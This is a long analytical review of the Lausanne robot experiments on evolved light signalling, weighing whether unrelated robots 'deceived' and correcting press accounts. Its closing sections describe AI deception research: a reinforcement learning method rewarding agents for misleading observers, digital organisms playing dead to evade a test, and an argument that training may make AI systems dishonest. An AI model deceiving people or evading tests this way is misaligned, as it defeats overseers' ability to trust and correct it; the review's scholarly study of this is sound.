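The dark lamps come close to meeting this condition. A robot attracted to blue tends to turn towards the side with more of it, so when the lamps at the food go out, a single lit robot elsewhere can become the strongest attraction. But selection favoured dark lamps because they kept competitors away from the food, and it made no difference to a feeding robot where those competitors went instead. The misdirection was probably a side effect of the dark lamps rather than their function.

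### The argument of 2007

Floreano and colleagues based their claim on three observations about unrelated robots selected as individuals, from which they drew a conclusion:

1. Robots tended to light up when they were far from the food.
2. In most replicates, robots were nevertheless attracted to blue light.
3. Colonies with working lamps performed worse than colonies with disabled ones.
4. Light far from the food therefore evolved as a deceptive strategy that reduced competition near it.

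The observations are sound, but they do not establish that the robots deceived one another. Robots could come to light up mostly far from the food in two ways. They could evolve to turn their lamps on there as a lure, or they could evolve to turn them off at the food and change little elsewhere. Mitri and colleagues found in 2009 that robots lit up less often everywhere as they evolved, which favours the second explanation. If luring others away had greatly raised a robot's score, lamps away from the food should have come on more often than at random. Producing light did not in itself lower a robot's score, so those lamps could have stayed on simply because selection against them was weak.

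The half-second test with a stationary robot shows that blue light could draw robots closer, but it doesn't show that robots in real trials left a good route to the food to follow a blue light. Nobody has published how often that happened.

A robot also seems to have had little to gain from a lure. It competed with 999 other robots for one of 200 places, and only nine of them shared its arena, so lowering their scores would hardly improve its rank. A lure could raise the robot's own score by leaving more room at the food, but only if it got there while its followers were still away from it, and by then its lamp would usually be off. Staying dark at the food helps much more directly, because it discourages competitors when their presence would lower the robot's score.

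The 2007 explanation implies that robots scored higher if they emitted light away from the food. The researchers could have tested this with data they already had, but Mitri calculated selection pressure only for light near the food. The same calculation for light elsewhere would test the claim.

### The authors' revision

The second chapter of Mitri's thesis retells the 2007 experiments, often word for word, but drops the word "deceptive". Where the paper describes a "deceptive signaling strategy", the chapter describes a strategy that "led to a significant decrease in group performance". The paper also calls emitting light far from the food a deceptive strategy for reducing competition, while the chapter says only that it evolves "to decrease competition near the food". In her introduction, Mitri writes that the treatment produced "what looks like a deceptive communication system", and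 the following chapter explains it as the suppression of information.

The thesis is not fully consistent with this account. According to its conclusion, robots evolved to reduce their light at the food and "instead produce signals in other areas of the arena", which sounds more like luring. But robots also came to light up less often in those areas, so "instead" seems too strong.

Concealment explains why the lamps were dark at the food, but not why the robots scored poorly. In the control colonies, no lamp worked, so robots learned nothing from blue light. A colony that hid everything should have done as well as these controls, and one that still revealed a little information should have done slightly better. Unrelated robots with working lamps did worse than the controls, so something about the light must have harmed them. Mitri acknowledges that suppression does not resolve this paradox.

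### The robots with extreme responses

Mitri attributed the 4.7% loss in average score to the 2.3% of robots that either chased blue light or fled from it and scored close to zero. Those scores explain a little less than half of the loss. To account for all of it, these robots would have had to spend about as much time at the poison as other robots spent at the food. However, the 4.7% was estimated from 20 replicates, so the true loss may be smaller.

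These robots might also have affected their companions, though probably for the better, because a robot that never finds the food leaves more room there for the others.

If the rest of the loss was spread in small amounts across ordinary robots, Mitri could easily have missed it. She compared robots only with others from the same populations, so she could not have detected a small loss that every robot shared, including the best. The unexplained loss is about 0.007 on the thesis's scale. Among robots with the best response, performance had a standard deviation of 0.16, more than 20 times as large. A loss that small would be hard to detect even by comparing robots with different levels of response.

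### Robots that could not see the light

The later experiment with blind robots raises the same problem. When relatedness was zero, robots that could see blue light performed worse than robots that could not, which seems to be deception in exactly the sense used in the thesis.

To explain the difference, Mitri and colleagues write that when robots could see the light, selection removed the information that the blind robots' lamps inadvertently provided, "thus reducing performance". This explains why the blind robots' light was more reliable, but not why those robots performed better, because they could not see the light and so could not use the information in it.

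The explanation would fit a comparison between two sighted populations, one whose lamps flash at random and one whose light signals evolve. If the robots with random lamps performed better, the evolved signals would be unreliable by the thesis's definition. Mitri plots the performance of both populations but does not report a test of the difference.

The blind control does not prove deception either. It compares populations that evolved separately for 500 generations, whereas the thesis's definition concerns what would happen to a receiver if it did not perceive a particular signal. These two comparisons can give different results. In a population full of blue light, a robot might do slightly better by following the light than by ignoring it, even though the whole population would have done better if none of its members had ever been able to see blue.

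Harmful mutations could produce this situation without any false light. In the version of the controller with 11 inputs, 22 weights steer the tracks, and eight of these carry input from blue light. If a robot sees no blue light, mutations in those eight weights have no effect on its driving. At the normal mutation rate, a new genome has an average of 1.1 altered bits in the other 14 steering weights. When blue light is visible, alterations in all 22 weights can affect steering, and the average rises to about 1.8. Some of the mutations in the blue-light weights will make a robot chase or flee blue light so strongly that it misses the food, which may be how the 2.3% arose.

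The additional mutations would lower the scores of robots that can see blue light even if the light always indicated food correctly. Clones would lose points this way too, but their signals gain them more than enough to make up for it. Unrelated robots get only weak information from the light, which may not make up for the loss. The same reasoning applies to the controls with disabled lamps, because they also had no blue light to respond to. Both comparisons therefore combine any harm from misleading light with the harm from having a working response to light at all.

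A fairly simple experiment could separate the two. The researchers could repeat the trials of robots from the last generation, from many of the same starting positions, with one robot's blue inputs set to zero. Its companions would have the same genomes, so the change in its score would measure how perceiving the light affected it. If ordinary robots scored higher when blind to the light, the light misled them. If only the extreme responders improved, they would be the source of the harm, as Mitri proposed. If most ordinary robots scored lower when blind to it, the light helped them, and the loss must come from a minority of mutants.

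To test whether the light benefited its sender, researchers could turn off one robot's lamp whenever that robot is away from the food. If its own score fell, there would be some reason to call the light a lure. Evolving both seeing and blind populations at a low mutation rate would clarify the role of mutation. If harmful mutations cause most of the difference in performance between the two populations, that difference should nearly disappear. Mitri and colleagues lowered the rate for robots that could see, but they report no matching control with blind robots.

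### Light near the poison

Unrelated robots were more likely to light up near the poison than near the food. A robot that approaches such a light may end up on the black paper and lose points, so the light might seem like a lie.

The robots' weak attraction to blue light persisted, which suggests that following it benefited them on average, but some signals could still have been deceptive. False alarm calls in birds, for example, work because most alarm calls are true, and other birds would stop fleeing if most were false. Each kind of signal therefore has to be examined separately.

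Light near the poison meets most of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions for deception. Robots attracted to blue respond as if it meant food, and there is no food there. But the robot with the lit lamp has no evident benefit. It is losing points itself, and another robot's arrival at the poison does not stop the loss. At most, it might later find a little more room at the food. Unless someone shows that this extra room matters, light near the poison is an error rather than deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition.

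Among the clones that evolved the poison code, the same light was an honest warning, because their companions avoided blue.

### False alarms and empty caches

Some animals provide much clearer cases of deception. Mitri cites research on great tits, which give false alarm calls to scare other great tits away from a crowded food source. The others react to this established signal as they would to a real predator, and the caller gains access to the food they leave. Two species of flycatching birds and tufted capuchin monkeys behave similarly. Artiga and Paternotte note that subordinate capuchins use the calls to distract dominant ones.

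The closest the robots came to a false alarm was probably lighting up at the food in a colony where most of the others happened to avoid blue light. The researchers did not check whether the robots that did this benefited from it.

Ravens can mislead one another without using a signal. In *Leading a conspecific away from food in ravens (Corvus corax)?*, Bugnyar and Kotrschal describe an experiment in which four ravens searched for food hidden in clusters of boxes. A subordinate male found most of the food, and the dominant male began to displace him from boxes he had opened. When the subordinate was losing a lot of food this way, he started going to clusters without food and opening boxes there, which drew his rival away. The evidence comes from one bird's behaviour towards another, and Bugnyar and Kotrschal phrase their title as a question.

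In one respect, the raven resembles the robots more than the great tit does. Ravens open boxes to get food, and this happens to inform others, much as the robots' early light did. This raven also opened boxes where there was no food, which made the cue false. But he changed his behaviour as his losses grew, whereas a robot's weights were fixed for life. Evolution might still have produced a robot that left the food, lit up to draw a rival away, and returned with its lamp off, but Mitri and colleagues describe no such behaviour.

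### Why deceivers did not take over

Biologists once expected very little deception among animals. Hurd (2010) writes in *Honest Signaling* that early students of animal behaviour mostly thought communication benefited both sides and that evolution made signals clearer and more effective. In 1978, the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs objected that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the individual performing it. If a mutant that deceives others has more offspring than honest members of its species, its descendants will inherit the habit and deception will spread. "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information", they wrote, in a passage that Searcy and Nowicki quote.

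The ethologist Robert Hinde called the critics' account of the earlier view a "straw man". He replied that his colleagues had mainly studied animals in conflict, such as those torn between attack and retreat. These animals could hardly tell others what they would do next, because they could not predict it themselves.

A more serious difficulty for Dawkins and Krebs is that receivers evolve too. As false signals become common, selection favours individuals that ignore them, leaving fewer receivers to deceive. In their later article, Searcy and Nowicki conclude that at equilibrium, signals should be reliable enough for receivers to benefit overall from responding. This limits deception but does not eliminate it. Wiley (2015), in *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?*, argues that honesty and deception are both stable features of communication in noisy conditions.

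Mitri instead concludes from the robots that "deception is not the only outcome to be expected when interests conflict". Individuals can also suppress information they have been giving away inadvertently.

This adds to Dawkins and Krebs's argument more than it refutes it. The deceivers they describe exploit honest signals that others already trust. The unrelated robots gave only an inadvertent cue, which they could easily stop giving by staying dark at the food. The selection rules also made false signals unrewarding, because a robot gained little from lowering its companions' scores. If the experimenters had instead bred from the best two robots of every colony, each point a companion lost would have improved a robot's chances of selection, and false light signals might have evolved more readily.

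A population that already had an honest code would be a fairer test of Dawkins and Krebs's prediction. Among clones that warn of the poison and avoid blue, a single unrelated robot could light up at the food and keep the others away, much like a great tit giving a false alarm. The colonies with a relatedness of 0.75 in the 2011 study had the right mix of seven clones and one unrelated robot. But a genome placed alone in one generation could end up in the majority in the next, where each robot's false signal would mislead its six clones. To give deceivers a chance, the experimenters would have to breed the lone robots separately from the clones.

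## Replications and later experiments

The evidence that unrelated robots evolve to hide food comes from one team, so it matters who has checked the result and how. Replicate runs guard against a fluke in one population. A laboratory that repeats its own experiment with different settings can show that the result doesn't depend on the original ones. An independent group that rebuilds the experiment from its published description can also expose errors in the original program. Testing the idea in a different system shows how widely it applies, but provides little evidence about whether the original result was correct, because the change of system might explain a different outcome.

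### Repetitions of the original experiment

The replicate runs are strong evidence that the result was not a fluke. In 2007, robots tended to light up away from the food in all 20 replicates of the treatment with unrelated robots and individual selection. If fewer than 86% of such runs generally ended this way, the chance of seeing it in all 20 would be below 5%.

The 2009 and 2011 studies count as repetitions by the same laboratory. They share three authors with the 2007 paper and use the same kind of simulated robot. If the original program contained a mistake, for instance in how it calculated the blue light reaching a camera, the later studies could easily have repeated it.

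No other group appears to have published a replication of the treatment in which unrelated robots were selected as individuals. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the design either, whether with evolution or with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to get more reward.

In the early 1990s, MacLennan and Burghardt evolved agents that shared information about their local surroundings, and rewarded both sender and receiver when the information got across. Noble and Cliff independently repeated the experiment at the University of Sussex and reported broadly similar results in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication* (1996).

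A lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent anyone from repeating the robot experiment today. One replicate requires six billion controller updates (1,000 robots × 10 trials × 1,200 time steps × 500 generations). Each update involves about 30 multiplications, plus the simulation of cameras and collisions. The conflicting descriptions of the controller are a bigger problem, though a new group could run both versions.

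A group replicating the experiments would learn most by checking the results that theory does not predict. Hamilton's rule gives good reason to expect unrelated robots to turn off their lights at the food, but it does not predict how much light would remain there or that being able to emit light would lower a colony's score.

### Clones with two colours of light

The Lausanne laboratory followed up the 2007 finding that clones evolved honest signals. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) gave robots lamps that could shine blue or green. Each colony had 20 clones in an arena with one food source and no poison. Robots could detect the food only when they were on top of it, so they had to find it by chance or by following other robots' lights. The researchers evolved 20 populations for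 1,000 generations, selecting genomes by the scores of individual robots.

In every population, robots evolved to shine one colour at the food, on average for 86% of the time they spent there. In 11 populations this was the only signal. In the other nine, robots also shone the second colour away from the food, marking places where there was none.

To find out whether the robots relied on these lights, the researchers blocked each colour separately, at the food and elsewhere. Blocking the second colour away from the food lowered the performance of the two-signal populations in every generation after the first, but never significantly affected the one-signal populations. The two kinds of population had begun to diverge within ten generations because different mutations arose by chance early on. They stayed different even though one signal worked better than two, probably because changing from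 one system to the other would have meant passing through intermediate stages that performed poorly, as with the food and poison codes of 2007.

The researchers then made the populations compete by putting ten clones from one in an arena with ten from another. They matched every population with each of the other 19, for a total of 760,000 tests. They measured performance as the proportion of time steps that a robot spent at the food.

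| | One-signal populations | Two-signal populations |
|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0.196 | 0.168 |
| Performance when mixed with rivals | 0.111 | 0.140 |
| Change | −43.6% | −16.1% |

The one-signal populations did better alone but worse among rivals. The two-signal robots had not evolved to mislead competitors, because during evolution every robot shared the arena only with its own clones. The contests began after evolution had finished, and their results did not affect selection. The second colour therefore evolved because it helped clones find food. Wischmann and colleagues likewise conclude that a signalling system can become robust to competitors without any selection for resisting them.

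Some robots probably misled their rivals by accident. If one population uses green light to mark food and another uses it to mark the absence of food, robots from the first population will follow the second population's green lights to the wrong places. The researchers could test this explanation by comparing contests between populations that use the same colour for food with contests between populations that use different colours.

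The colours may not explain the whole loss, because a robot in a mixed arena had only nine clones to help it find food, instead of 19. That would probably have lowered its score even if it had ignored its rivals. The averages also include contests between populations of the same kind. A one-signal population faced ten other one-signal populations and nine two-signal ones, so 0.111 and 0.140 are not scores from contests between the two kinds alone.

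The study is best seen as a replication by the same laboratory with a substantially different design. It supports the finding that clones evolve helpful signals and that the particular signals they evolve depend on chance. It does not test concealment, because no robots evolved among unrelated competitors.

### Lights that only relatives can see

Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, tested how signals arise in a different system. Their agents live on a square grid with food at random locations, and each has a light that it can turn on or off. An agent has no neural network. Its behaviour depends on four inherited numbers:

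- Brightness (b), from 0 to 1, is the probability that it uses its light.
- Contrast (c), from −1 to 1, determines how the light depends on food. At 1, an agent using its light shines only on food; at −1, only away from food; and at 0, at random.
- Mobility (m), from 0 to 1, is the probability that it moves.
- Directionality (d), from −1 to 1, determines whether it moves towards the nearest light, away from it or at random.

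The product bc measures how strongly an agent signals food, and md measures how strongly it follows lights. Agents communicate when both are close to 1. An agent with a bc close to −1 would shine everywhere except at the food, as the unrelated Lausanne robots tended to do.

Mutation could produce an agent that hid food, but hiding it would have given the agent no advantage. Agents could see only the lights of others with exactly the same four numbers, so a light at the food attracted only copies of the sender, and the sender's type gained whenever these copies found food. In the terms of the robot experiments, the relatedness between sender and receiver was always 1. Blythe and Scott-Phillips chose this design to study how communication begins without also having to explain what keeps it honest.

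They ran 500 simulations of 1,000 generations for each set of starting conditions. When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged, although it would have helped the agents. It could emerge if agents started out either lighting up at food or following lights, because the other behavior could then evolve.

Communication was more likely to emerge when the lights came first. Moving around helps an agent find food even if no other agent is signalling, but turning on a light is useless if no other agent follows it. When the researchers adjusted the agents' starting scores to cancel this advantage, the difference disappeared.

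When agents already followed lights, signalling evolved less readily if mutation could change their contrast than if the researchers fixed it at 1. Random changes hindered a useful signal even though no agent benefited from an unreliable light. Mutation also affected signalling among the unrelated Lausanne robots, but there it made more information available by repeatedly producing robots that lit up at the food.

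Blythe and Scott-Phillips seem to overstate the gap in earlier research when they write that no study had tested the conditions under which communication arises from scratch. The Lausanne experiments, which they do not cite, started from random behaviour and varied both relatedness and the level of selection. Mitri had presented her thesis as the first demonstration of how inadvertent information can evolve into a signal. The lattice model adds a clear comparison between starting with a signal and starting with a response, which the robot experiments lack.

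### A sender rewarded for the receiver's success

Honeybees returning to the hive dance to tell others where flowers are, which is an example of displaced communication, or communication about something that is not present. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues studied how it might begin. They placed one sender and one receiver on a ring with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which had food. Only the sender could detect the food, and the receiver could perceive the sender's signal only while both were in the nest.

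This study also came from Keller and Floreano's laboratories but used a new system. The sender and receiver both received the same score, based on how long the receiver spent at the food during the last 20 of 100 time steps. The sender could have hidden the food's location by behaving the same way wherever the food was, but this would have lowered its own score. Senders and receivers had separate genomes, so their common interest came from the shared score, much as it did for unrelated robots under colony-level selection.

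The researchers evolved 40 populations for 25,000 generations. Pairs that could communicate reached an average performance of 0.472, compared with about 0.2 for pairs that could not. An uninformed receiver could do no better than visit the same site every time, or divide its time among all five.

Receivers relied on the signal's timing to tell where the food was, although the senders' networks could vary its strength and the researchers had expected strength to convey the location. A sender that found food close to the nest returned sooner, so the receiver perceived its signal earlier and for longer. Shifting the start of the signal reduced performance in 38 of the 40 populations, and altering its duration did so in 21.

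Signal strength would have worked better than timing. When the researchers forced senders to move at a constant speed, which removed the information in their timing, the populations evolved to use signal strength and reached 0.510. But they took 42 times as many generations, on average, to do better than pairs without communication. None of the populations that had started with timing switched to signal strength, probably because they would have had to cross a similar fitness valley, where intermediate strategies perform worse.

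Bernard and colleagues conclude that the sender's return time began as a cue and became a signal. Performance rose above 0.2 an average of only 1.4 generations after the senders' timing began to depend on where the food was. This fits the earlier random-light experiment, in which robots also evolved a response to a cue.

The parallel is imperfect because the senders on the ring, unlike the robots in the arena, got nothing from the food themselves. After the first random genomes, selection could affect the senders' movements only through what the receiver did, so it is hard to identify a stage when their return time was purely a by-product of some other useful behaviour.

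### Eavesdroppers on a conversation

A model from another group, described in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues, 2016), comes closer to giving agents a reason to conceal something. Its simulated robots reproduced whenever two of them came close together. Each robot knew its own position but could not see the others. It continuously sent out a single number and received the number sent by its nearest neighbour.

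In 99 of 100 runs, robots evolved to send numbers that depended on their position, which helped pairs meet. In nine of these runs, a single number became ambiguous, and two robots had to exchange several to work out where to go. Grouchy and colleagues consider this a simple form of symbolic communication.

The researchers write that paired robots had no conflict of interest and no pressure to deceive, because both gained from meeting. But a third robot could sometimes overhear half of the exchange and might reach one of them first. The researchers suggest that the ambiguous code may have evolved partly because it prevented eavesdroppers from locating a potential mate.

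If this explanation is correct, the robots evolved to inform a partner while concealing the same information from a rival. The Lausanne robots could not do this, because their light looked the same to every other robot. Grouchy and colleagues did not test the explanation and left both overhearing and deceptive signals to future work. An experiment could test it by preventing third robots from overhearing and checking whether the ambiguous code still evolved.

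### Earlier models of honest signalling

Some models that preceded the 2007 Lausanne experiments included a stronger conflict between senders and receivers. In a 1994 model by Ackley and Littman, individuals gained nothing directly from telling the truth. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, honest communication evolved because individuals mostly talked to family, but "information parasites" could exploit it. In 1998 seminar notes on *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*, Tal describes how successful communicators nearly died out after other organisms evolved a way to mislead them. Tal also notes that Ackley and Littman ran each version of their model only once or twice.

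Mitri criticises these earlier studies for not establishing that relatedness made signals honest. Ackley and Littman, and separately Oliphant (1996), placed offspring close to their parents, which made neighbours more closely related but also changed who competed with whom. Mirolli and Parisi (2005), in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, addressed the problem of a language that benefits only the hearer. They varied the probability that agents would communicate with siblings and found that signals improved as it rose, but Mitri considers the result only indicative because they did not analyse it statistically. She also objects that signalling did not reduce fitness in their model or in Ackley and Littman's, though both claimed to study altruism. Producing light did not directly reduce the Lausanne robots' fitness either, but it attracted competitors, which did.

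### The result in reviews of swarm robotics

Swarm robotics is the design of groups of robots that coordinate through local interactions, without a central controller. Researchers in this field still cite the 2007 experiment, mainly as an example of useful communication.

In *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) call the original study prominent and describe how its robots evolved to signal either the food or the poison. They report that robots with lamps performed better than robots without them, but do not mention that lamps made performance worse among unrelated robots selected as individuals. That result is a direct counterexample to the conclusion they draw from this and similar studies, that evolved communication gives populations an advantage over those that evolved without it.

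Cambier and colleagues' main objection to evolved signals is that the robots' signals and responses stay fixed once evolution ends, so a swarm cannot adapt its communication to a new environment. They prefer language games, in which robots agree on words while they work. In the simplest version, a robot broadcasts a word for an object. A listener that already knows the word discards its other words for the object, and one that does not adds it to its list. Over repeated exchanges, the swarm settles on one word. This gives the swarm a shared code, but a robot that knows the code could still have a reason not to signal food.

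In their 2025 review, Cazenille and colleagues pay more attention to conflicting interests. They cite the 2007 paper to show that relatedness and shared interests can benefit communication, but do not discuss the unrelated robots or call any of them deceptive. They also warn that competition can lead robots to develop less efficient communication to gain an advantage.

They cite Wischmann and colleagues for this warning, but that experiment does not support it. The less efficient two-signal system evolved among clones, before the robots had met any rivals, and its advantage in the later contests was accidental. The 2007 and 2009 experiments with unrelated robots would have been a better example, because competition favoured the robots that revealed less information.

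Designers of robot swarms can often avoid this problem by giving every robot the same controller and optimizing it for the whole group's performance, which makes the robots clones with a common goal. Cazenille and colleagues are more concerned with swarms that keep learning after deployment, in which robots pass parts of their controllers to their neighbours. Successful parts spread, so the parts compete much as genes do, and even a slight mismatch between what a robot measures as success and what the group needs can make the whole swarm perform worse. The treatment with unrelated robots is more relevant to these swarms than to swarms of clones.

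In much of the work on communication in reinforcement learning that Cazenille and colleagues review, the agents also share a goal. One widely used method adjusts the sender's network to increase the receiver's reward. This trains the sender to be helpful, so concealment is unlikely to emerge.

To repeat the Lausanne experiment with reinforcement learning, researchers would have to reward each robot for its own feeding. Giving all the robots the same network would not be enough to reproduce the clones. In evolution, a genome shared by ten robots benefits when any of them scores well. In the usual form of reinforcement learning with individual rewards, an action gets credit only for the later rewards of the robot that took it, even if the others have identical networks. In the earlier example, where a light loses the sender 10 points and gains its companions 160, training would therefore teach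 even identical robots to turn the light off. Researchers could correct for this by adding a fraction of the companions' points to each robot's reward. That fraction would correspond to relatedness, and the robots should learn to keep the light on once it exceeded 10/160, the same threshold Hamilton's rule gives for evolution.

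## How the press and writers on AI deception have used the result

Swarm roboticists mostly cite the Lausanne experiments for their helpful signals. Journalists and researchers interested in deceptive machines have paid more attention to the unrelated robots. Floreano and colleagues used the word "deceptive" in the abstract of their 2007 paper and later dropped it, but many of these writers kept using it. Some also described events that appear in neither the 2007 nor the 2009 paper.

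### Clans and outsiders

In 2007, MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* described robots that used their lights to tell their "clan" about food. It reported that when outsiders with different genomes joined them, clan members sometimes blinked far from the food to draw the outsiders away. According to the writer, the researchers concluded that kinship and group survival had led robots to help one another and deceive outsiders.

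The 2007 experiments never introduced strangers to a colony of clones. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the robots that hid the food were in the unrelated colonies.

Concealment came from competition between unrelated individuals, and selection among colonies favoured honest signals. The most serious mistake in the coverage is to reverse this cause, leading readers to conclude that belonging to a group makes robots deceive outsiders. The laboratory's later work doesn't support that conclusion either. In some of the 2011 colonies, seven clones shared an arena with one unrelated robot but could not tell it apart from the others, and light was a more reliable signal there than in colonies without any clones.

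### Bait at the poison

The magazine Discover spoke to Floreano for its article *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*. In it, Abrams described "cheater" robots that lit up to signal to others that the poison was food, then went to the real food and fed with their lights off.

The papers partly support this. Mitri and colleagues found in 2009 that unrelated robots lit up more often near the poison than near the food, and that most populations were still attracted to blue light. A robot that followed a light near the poison could have ended up on the black paper.

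The signalling score that Floreano and colleagues used in 2007 may have encouraged the idea. It compares only the light near the food with the light near the poison. A robot that lights up 2% of the time at the food and 12% at the poison scores −0.10, which groups it with the poison signallers even though it is dark most of the time at both.

Neither paper supports the rest of the story, in which robots gain by luring others to the poison. The scoring also makes it unlikely that a robot would benefit from doing so. In the earlier example with five feeding robots, one more arrival reduced each robot's score by 10 points. A robot that kept one rival away by advertising the poison would lose the same 10 points in ten time steps, or half a second, on the black paper. It would then have to drive about two metres to the food, scoring nothing on the way.

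*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and robots, lends the claim more authority because Mitri and Keller are among its many authors. According to the collection, when some robots had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to signal blue at the poison instead. It compares this to aggressive mimicry, in which a predator imitates something that attracts its prey. It gives no figures, and nobody has published evidence that the robots signaling at the poison benefited.

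In the same passage, the collection also reports, citing a personal communication, that some competing robots kept their lamps on at the food but drove behind it, so that the food source hid their light. This is possible if the food source was opaque and as tall as the lamps. A robot with a radius of 6 cm, pressed against the far side of a food source with a radius of 10 cm, would be completely hidden across a wedge about 29 degrees wide.

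If robots did this often, it would affect how to read the 2009 results, because Mitri and colleagues counted a robot as lit near the food whether or not others could see it. Some of the 11.2% of robots that lit up there more than half the time may have revealed less than this measure implies. The information index would not have this problem, because it uses what the searching robots' cameras received.

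### Robots that died for others

Abrams also described robots that were "veritable heroes", signalling danger and dying to save others. Abrams then quoted Floreano, who compared this to an animal that cries out when it sees a predator and gets eaten while the others escape, and added, "I never expected to see this in robots."

This claim is based on the interview. The 2007 paper does report that robots in some colonies lit up at the poison and that their companions avoided the light. A robot giving this warning was losing points, so Floreano's comparison had some basis. But no robot died during a trial, and the paper gives no evidence that robots stayed at the poison longer to warn others.

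A robot could not easily have "died" in the sense of leaving no descendants, either. Under colony-level selection, a robot that gave a warning had the same chance of reproducing as the robots it warned. Under individual-level selection, a clone that lost points at the poison might not be selected to reproduce, but the other nine robots in its colony carried the same genome.

### The coverage of 2009

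When the second paper appeared, Yong described it fairly accurately on the blog Not Exactly Rocket Science, and other outlets based their coverage on that post. Yong correctly wrote that the robots flashed at random at first and that each generation had 100 groups of ten.

Popular Science credited the blog but changed two of its facts. It reported that 1,000 robots formed ten groups and that the researchers had programmed the first generation to turn on the light when they found food. Putting 100 robots in each arena would have made the competition far more severe than it was, since only eight could fit at the food.

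No one had programmed the robots to report food, and the Popular Science version's mistake on this point is the more serious one. It turns the experiment into a story about honest machines that learned to lie, when selection had reduced the information that the robots gave away by accident.

Engadget's *Researchers create robots that can learn to lie and deceive, on purpose* repeated the story that young robots flashed to tell their companions about food, and added that they had learned "scheming". The researchers never rewarded hiding, and a robot's few dozen weights could not represent a purpose.

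*Robots Learn to Lie* (Live Science) and *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive* (Strickland, 2009) both described the random flashing correctly. But Strickland called the robots "greedy deception-bots", and Live Science brought up HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked whether robots should be allowed to learn to lie. The coverage also contained several smaller errors.

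| Account | Claim | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | Robots lived for two minutes | A trial lasted one minute, and each robot had ten |
| Abrams | Poison drained the robots' batteries | Poison lowered a robot's score |
| Popular Science | A third of robots evolved to look for the liars | 32.6% tended to move away from blue light, which robots hiding the food did not emit there |
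| Live Science | The best robots survived after 100 rounds | Selection followed every generation, which had 100 groups |
| Engadget | Sharing made the food run out faster | The food never ran out, but the space around it did |
| Strickland | A few robots avoided blue light | About a third did |

### Researchers who build deceptive robots

Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech developed robots designed to deceive. In 2009, they presented an algorithm that lets a robot recognise when a situation warrants deception. They cite the 2007 experiment as earlier work on the subject and write that its unrelated robots evolved signals that "compelled them to signal that they were near food when they were not". They repeat this description in *Acting Deceptively* (2011).

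The description is an understandable reading of the 2007 paper, in which Floreano and colleagues reported that the robots lit up far from the food and called this deceptive. But it treats every light as a signal of food. The robots may have lit up far from the food only because selection had not eliminated this behaviour.

Wagner and Arkin, following Bond and Robinson, define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. The Lausanne robots fit this definition poorly, because nobody has shown that they benefited from lighting up away from the food, and keeping their lights off at the food is hard to call a false communication.

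Wagner and Arkin's own robots deceive in a much fuller sense. In their main example, a robot hides from an enemy in one of three corridors. The robot has a table of what each side gains from every combination of hiding place and search. It leaves tracks towards a corridor it doesn't intend to use, which leads the enemy to act on a false version of the table. The algorithm recommends deception only if the two sides' interests conflict and the robot's result depends on what the enemy does.

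Both conditions also held among the unrelated Lausanne robots once they crowded around the food. But selection over many generations had favoured a fixed habit that happened to suit those conditions, without any robot assessing them.

In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, a 2012 report on research for the US Navy, Arkin again lists the 2007 paper among the earliest work on robot deception, and describes its subject as the "evolutionary edge" that deceit can provide within a group of robots. A robot that stayed dark at the food did have an edge over one that lit up there, but colonies of unrelated robots scored 4.7% lower with working lamps than without. Arkin sees a valuable role for deception in warfare but warns of serious ethical concerns if the methods spread to other uses.

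### A game of hidden roles

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, a reinforcement learning study, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) cite the 2007 paper and write that "teams of robots" evolved deceptive strategies that reduced competition for food "by causing harm to opponents". The robots competed as individuals, so "teams" repeats the confusion in MIT Technology Review. They kept competitors away from the food mainly by not attracting them, and harm to the others was a consequence of this rather than the means.

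Aitchison and colleagues contrast the robots' lamp, which is either on or off, with the long sequences of actions that their own agents must learn. In their game, red players try to kill a general, blue players try to rescue him, and green players harvest trees. Most players do not know one another's roles. The researchers gave some red players extra reward for actions that would mislead observers about their role.

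To calculate the bonus, an agent estimates how an observer would interpret its action:

ρ = (probability of the action given the agent's true role) / (probability of the action averaged over all roles)

The average gives each role the weight the observer is thought to assign it. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive when an action makes the agent's true role look less likely.

As an invented example, suppose an observer considers all three roles equally likely, and a red player would shoot in a certain direction 60% of the time and a blue or green player 10% of the time. The average is about 27%, so if a red player shoots that way, ρ is 2.25 and the bonus is −0.81 with natural logarithms. The observer's belief that the player is red would rise from 33% to 75%. If the player instead does something that red players do 10% of the time and the others 40% of the time, ρ is 0.33, the bonus is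 1.10, and the observer's belief would fall to 11%.

Red players trained with the bonus deceived others effectively and also performed better. These agents learned to predict what others would think of them, and the researchers rewarded them for misleading others, whereas the Lausanne robots could not predict anything and gained no points for hiding the food.

More recent work on robot communication describes the result more accurately. *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) cites both papers and reports that selection favoured suppressing information when the robots' interests conflicted, but does not call this "deception".

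The result is less prominent in the wider literature on AI deception. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) surveys over a dozen systems that learned to deceive but cites neither Lausanne paper. It does include a different case, taken from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, in which digital organisms learned to play dead during a test meant to eliminate the faster-replicating ones.

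### From robots to AI systems

The robots could still be relevant to AI, even where writers on the subject do not mention them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When interests conflict, selecting individuals by their results can make their signals uninformative.
2. This requires neither an intention to deceive nor a model of other minds.
3. Training an AI system is selection of a similar kind.
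4. An AI system may therefore become dishonest without anyone teaching it to.

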